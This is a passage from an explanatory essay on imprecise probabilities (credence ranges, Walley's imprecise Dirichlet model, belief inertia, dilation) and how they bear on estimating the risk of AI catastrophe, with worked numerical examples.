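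People may also fail to change their minds when the results come in. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Argument without new results seems to change minds even less. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament didn't materially change the views of either the specialists or the superforecasters. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk.

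## Is a range of probabilities a better starting point than one number?

People who still disagree about AI catastrophe after sharing their evidence do so partly because they started from different probabilities. Someone who sees no reason to start at 50% rather than 0.39% could start with a range instead, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. The idea is at least a century old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on imprecise belief quotes Keynes in 1921 denying that anyone can give a numerical value to the probability of every argument.

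### One person as a committee

A range for one event leaves out how that event relates to others, so the usual model is a set of complete probability assignments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in one person's head. Each member has a precise credence in everything and updates it by Bayes' rule, and the person holds only the opinions that all the members share. If the members' credences in AI catastrophe run from 10% to 60%, the person thinks catastrophe is more likely than a fair coin landing heads five times in a row, but has no opinion on whether it is more likely than the coin landing heads once. Dung's upper and lower estimates and the economists' identification region are also ranges, but they put limits on an unknown answer, whereas the committee's range describes what the person believes.

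The philosopher James Joyce argues that a single number hides the difference between the balance of the evidence (which side it favours, and how strongly) and its weight (how much of it there is). For example, someone who has watched a hundred tosses of a fair coin and someone who knows nothing about a bent coin would both put the chance of heads at 50%. On Joyce's view, the first person's credence is exactly 50%, while the second person's is the whole range from 0 to 100%.

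Defenders of single numbers answer that the weight of evidence already shows in how far new evidence would move a credence. As with the earlier coins, one more head would move the ignorant person much further than the informed one. But that doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the coin they know. Daniel Ellsberg described a similar preference in 1961, with an urn that holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests they think red is more likely than blue, and the second suggests the opposite, so no single set of probabilities fits both. A range of 0 to 2/3 for blue does fit both, if people dislike betting at unknown odds. The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest instead that people choose this way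 because they are used to bets that somebody may have rigged.

### Ignorance without a favoured list

For someone ignorant about AI, a range also has the advantage that it needn't depend on how they list the outcomes. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) uses two principles to represent ignorance. Symmetry means that swapping the names of two outcomes changes nothing. Embedding means that the credence in an event stays the same when somebody splits or merges outcomes. No single probability can satisfy both, because symmetry gives extinction 1/2 on the two-outcome list and 1/3 once the list includes permanent disempowerment, while embedding requires the probability to stay the same.

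A committee that contains every possible opinion satisfies both principles, because its members' credences in extinction range from 0 to 1 on either list. Norton's single degree of belief, I, also stays the same when an outcome is split, but the committee has the advantage that each member can update as usual.

In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Bradley (2022) uses the committee to distinguish ignorance from known symmetry. If a person knows nothing about a die, one member may favour a six as long as another favours a one just as strongly. Every member must give each face a probability of 1/6 once the person has examined the die and found that it is a uniform cube.

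Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants to bring a similar distinction into public debate. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a six-sided die with three hidden faces. One visible face has a star and the other two are blank. Since one face in six is known to have a star, what Lohn calls the Belief in a star is 1/6. Only two faces are known to be blank, so up to four could have a star, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

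Similarly, the concerned forecasters' initial 25% could mean 25% Belief in catastrophe, 75% Belief in no catastrophe and no ignorance. It could also mean 0.1% Belief in catastrophe, 0.3% Belief in no catastrophe and 99.6% ignorance, since 0.1 is a quarter of 0.4. A policymaker would want to know which. But the second version yields 25% only if one sets the ignorance aside. If one divides it equally between the two outcomes, the same evidence gives 49.9%, so anyone who converts these figures back into a p(doom) must again decide how to treat the ignorance.

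### Walley's model

A range from 0 to 1 isn't much help unless evidence can narrow it. The statistician Peter Walley designed the imprecise Dirichlet model to do this. Walley (1996) introduced it with the example of a bag of marbles whose contents nobody knows, and Bernard (2006) goes through the mathematics in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*.

Six draws from the bag give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. Take a person who began with a credence of t that a marble would be red, and who held it as firmly as if it came from s earlier draws. After k reds in N draws, their credence that the next marble is red is

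P = (k + s × t) / (N + s)

Laplace's rule is the case where t is 1/2 and s is 2. Walley fixes s but lets the committee include every t between 0 and 1, so the range runs from

k/(N + s) to (k + s)/(N + s)

With s = 2, one red in six draws gives a range of 1/8 to 3/8. Before any draws, the range is 0 to 1. The formula doesn't include the number of colours, so nobody has to list them in advance.

For AI, if each of the seventy years since 1956 counts as a draw, then k is 0, N is 70, and with s = 2 the probability of a catastrophe next year ranges from 0 to 2/72, or 2.8%. The table compares this range with Laplace's rule, which becomes (k + J)/(N + K) for a list of K outcomes when J of them count as catastrophes.

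| Possible outcomes of a year | Laplace's rule | Walley's range |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, no catastrophe | 1.4% | 0 to 2.8% |
| Extinction, permanent disempowerment, neither | 2.7% | 0 to 2.8% |
| Ten kinds of catastrophe, no catastrophe | 12.3% | 0 to 2.8% |

Dividing catastrophe into ten kinds makes the estimate from Laplace's rule almost nine times as high, and leaves Walley's range where it was.

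### What someone still has to choose

The 2.8% depends on s, the number of observations it takes to halve the width of the initial range. If s is close to zero, one red marble makes a person nearly certain that all the marbles are red, and if s is very large, they learn almost nothing from any realistic number of draws. Bernard suggests 1 or 2, partly because a range with s of at least 1 covers the answers from several rival statistical methods. That is a reasonable convention for statisticians, but it isn't based on anything about AI.

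Engineers who study rare failures have found s = 2 too small. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, discuss a system with four redundant components. Of 36 recorded failures, 35 involved one component and one involved two. An analyst had expected all four to fail together in 0.5% of cases. With s = 2, those 36 failures are enough to cut that estimate to about 0.03%, which Troffaes and colleagues consider much too fast a drop. They prefer to let s range from 1 to 10, which keeps the upper estimate at 0.11%. To set the top of that range, they ask how many single failures it should take to halve one's upper probability of several components failing together. For AI, the matching question is how many safe years should halve one's highest credence in catastrophe next year, and people who disagree about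 AI will disagree about that too.

Somebody must also decide what counts as a trial. The table below gives the upper limit for next year, and the lower limit is zero in every case.

| What counts as a trial | Safe trials so far | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each year since *Homo sapiens* appeared | 300,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0007% | 0.003% |
| Each year since AI research began | 70 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 12.5% |
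| Each year since the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 20% | 33.3% | 71.4% |
| Each year with AI that could overpower humanity | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Many people who worry about AI would choose the last row, where the range is as wide as it was at the start. The small figure in the second row covers only one year, and for the next seventy years the same model with s = 2 gives a range of 0 to 75%.

The model also assumes that people can directly observe how each trial turned out. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) deals with cases where they can't. Suppose researchers want to know how often training produces a dangerous system, and dangerous systems sometimes pass the safety test. Walley's committee includes members who are arbitrarily close to certain that every system is dangerous. If the test were perfect, they would have to lower their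 estimates as soon as systems passed. Because it is imperfect, they can attribute each pass to error, so the upper limit stays at 100% however many systems pass.

### A range that never narrows

Total ignorance causes the same trouble with any evidence that falls short of proof. Suppose the committee has a member for every credence in AI catastrophe between 0 and 1, and it learns something that is 1,000 times as likely if there will be no catastrophe. A member who started at 50% drops to 0.1%, but one who started at 99.9% drops only to 50%, and one who started at 99.9999% is still at 99.9%. Every credence between 0 and 1 is still held by some member, so the range hasn't changed. This is called belief inertia, and Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* treats it as a problem for anyone who includes every credence compatible with the evidence.

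Walley accepted the result. He thought that a range from 0 to 1 was a trivial model that suited complete ignorance, but that people with practical problems should start with a slightly narrower one. In the example above, leaving out the extremes is enough. If the members start between 1% and 99%, the same evidence moves them to between 0.001% and 9%.

With repeated trials, a range that leaves out the extremes can still include members that barely change with evidence. A member could start at 50%, with that figure weighted as heavily as if it came from a million earlier years. After seventy safe years, it would still be at 49.997%. Bradley, who credits Vallinder with the point, therefore excludes such members by putting a maximum on s.

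*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* sets out the resulting dilemma, which is that a range was supposed to reflect only the evidence, but escaping inertia seems to require something more. Bradley answers that the maximum can express how cautious a person is about drawing conclusions, and that rational people may differ in this. He may well be right, but then maximums of 2 and 70 are both acceptable, and after the same seventy safe years they give upper limits of 2.8% and 50%.

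### Evidence that widens a range

Roger White's coin example shows that evidence can also make a range wider, which philosophers call dilation. In a version about AI, someone who knows the future takes a fair coin and paints over both sides so that you can't tell which is heads. They write the true answer, either "catastrophe" or "no catastrophe", on the heads side and the false answer on the tails side. Before the toss, your credence in heads is exactly 50%. The coin lands with "catastrophe" showing. It therefore landed heads if and only if there will be a catastrophe, so your credence in heads must now equal your credence in catastrophe. If you are completely ignorant about AI, both credences are now the whole range from 0% to 100%.

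The same would have happened if "no catastrophe" had come up, so you knew beforehand that you would lose your precise opinion about the coin whichever words you saw. White thinks this is irrational, because someone who knows what their credence will be after learning more should already have that credence.

The committee helps explain the result. A member who gives catastrophe 10% will have a 10% credence in heads after seeing "catastrophe" and 90% after seeing "no catastrophe". For a member who gives it 80%, the figures are 80% and 20%. Both have learned something about the coin, and they disagree about it only because they disagree about AI. Only a member whose credence in catastrophe is exactly 50% learns nothing about the coin from the words. The range of credences in heads is the same whichever words appear, but the members' positions within it are reversed, so White's rule doesn't pick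 out one state of belief to adopt in advance. Eva and Stern add, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, that a much broader class of theories also allows rational people to become less opinionated as they gather evidence.

Dilation still has an awkward consequence. Before the toss, you would pay $40 for a ticket worth $100 if the coin lands heads. After looking at the coin, you might be unwilling to buy it at any price. Free information never makes decisions worse in expectation for people with single credences, but dilation partly undermines that guarantee for people who use ranges.

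### Turning down a sure gain

Adam Elga objects that people with imprecise credences can turn down a guaranteed profit. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias is offered two bets, one after the other. Bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails. Bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Accepting both guarantees $5. At a credence of p in heads, A is worth 15 − 25p dollars and B is worth 25p − 10, so as p ranges from 0 to 1, each bet is worth anything from −$10 to $15. The person therefore seems free to turn down A and then B. Elga concluded that rational credences must be single numbers.

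However, the two values add up to $5 whatever p is, so every member prefers taking both bets to taking neither. A person who plans ahead can rule out refusing both. Other philosophers pointed out that some decision rules for imprecise credences forbid refusing both, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Bradley and Katie Steele object that such rules give strange advice in other cases, and defend rules that permit refusing both. Either way, the difficulty is about how to act on an imprecise belief. It doesn't give an ignorant person evidence about the coin or a reason to prefer one value of p to another.

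### The ranges people actually give

In theory, a range of probabilities can be neutral between different lists of outcomes, but the ranges people give may not be. In the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, untrained people's upper and lower limits still shifted towards an equal share for each listed outcome, although they could have avoided this by giving wider ranges.

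When the wording suggested one list and the correct answer depended on another, some participants did better by widening their ranges to include both. For the question about Sunday's weather, that would mean answering "14% to 50%". The paper concludes that ranges may suit people with conflicting information about the list better than single numbers do. But people can only allow for lists they have thought of. Someone who knows only the two shortest lists for AI catastrophe might answer "50% to 67%", while the larger set of lists compared earlier gave figures from 0.39% to 93.75%.

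### Must there be a best guess?

*Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that people with thin evidence needn't settle on a best guess, though they often feel they should. The example is whether pausing AI development would make an existential catastrophe less likely. A pause might give safety researchers time to catch up, but it might also come too early to help them, or restrain only the careful developers. After much thought, a person may be unable to say which effect is more likely, and yet the two may not seem equally likely. If forced, they would guess that a pause helps, but the guess would feel arbitrary.

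This differs from a credence of 50%. Suppose the person gave some weight to an open letter that called for a pause and had nearly 34,000 signatures, and the signatures then rise to 40,000. Someone at exactly 50% should now lean towards thinking that a pause helps. For someone with a range of 40% to 70%, both limits rise slightly but the range still includes 50%, so they remain undecided.

DiGiovanni admits that the limits of such a range are also arbitrary, and claims only that a range is less arbitrary than a single number. Averaging over the range, which a critic might suggest doing with equal weights if no better ones are available, gives different results depending on whether one averages before or after multiplying probabilities. If the chance that somebody builds superintelligence is 20% to 80%, and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe is 10% to 90%, the chance of both is 2%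 to 72%, with a midpoint of 37%. Multiplying the midpoints of the two original ranges, which are both 50%, gives 25%.

The best argument against starting with a range comes from forecasting. DiGiovanni quotes a critic, Lewis, who points out that people who make precise forecasts about murky geopolitical questions do better than chance. They would have thrown away information by refusing to narrow their beliefs, and people who refuse to guess about AI may be doing the same. DiGiovanni replies that a range isn't a random guess, and that nobody has shown that forecasters are accurate about the far future. This reply is strong for the long-run effects of a pause but weaker for what AI will be able to do in two years, where forecasters can check their results and a range of 0 to 1 would ignore what they know. For extinction itself, a good record on other questions is weak evidence of accuracy,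 as Narayanan and Kapoor argued.

### Talking to people who reject the number

In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that many disputes about p(doom) are about how well anyone can predict such things. Ngo uses "Knightian uncertainty" for possible flaws or gaps in a person's model of the world that they can't account for directly. Some people report the probability their model implies, while others first adjust it for those gaps. When someone in the first group says "90%", someone in the second hears a claim to impossible foresight, and they argue about that instead of about AI. Ngo thinks this spoiled much of his debate with Yudkowsky.

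He advises making claims about the model, such as "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive". A speaker who does give 90% should add that the figure includes no allowance for unknown flaws in the model. Listeners can then discuss the paths, regardless of whether their own allowance would lower the figure to 80% or to 10%.

Ngo would ideally report three figures, such as 10% catastrophe, 20% no catastrophe and 70% Knightian uncertainty. In practice, he says, people add the uncertain share to whichever side doesn't bear the burden of proof. With these figures, the reported chance of catastrophe would be 10% if pessimists bear the burden and 80% if optimists do. Ngo calls the habit unprincipled, which is partly why he would rather avoid the numbers.

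One commenter replied that the disagreement often isn't a misunderstanding, because people such as Cowen reject Yudkowsky's whole way of reasoning about AI, however carefully he words it. Another raised a problem for the allowance itself. Doubting a pessimistic model lowers p(doom) only if the prior one falls back on is more reassuring. Suppose the model gives 90% and has a 30% chance of being badly wrong. The overall credence is then

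0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × (credence in catastrophe if the model is wrong)

which comes to 63.3% if the fallback is 1%, 78% if it is 50% and 91.5% if it is 95%. The fallback applies where the person's understanding has failed, so it is an ignorance prior. But it affects only 30% of the total. If the person refuses to choose it and lets it run from 0 to 100%, their overall credence runs from 63% to 93%.
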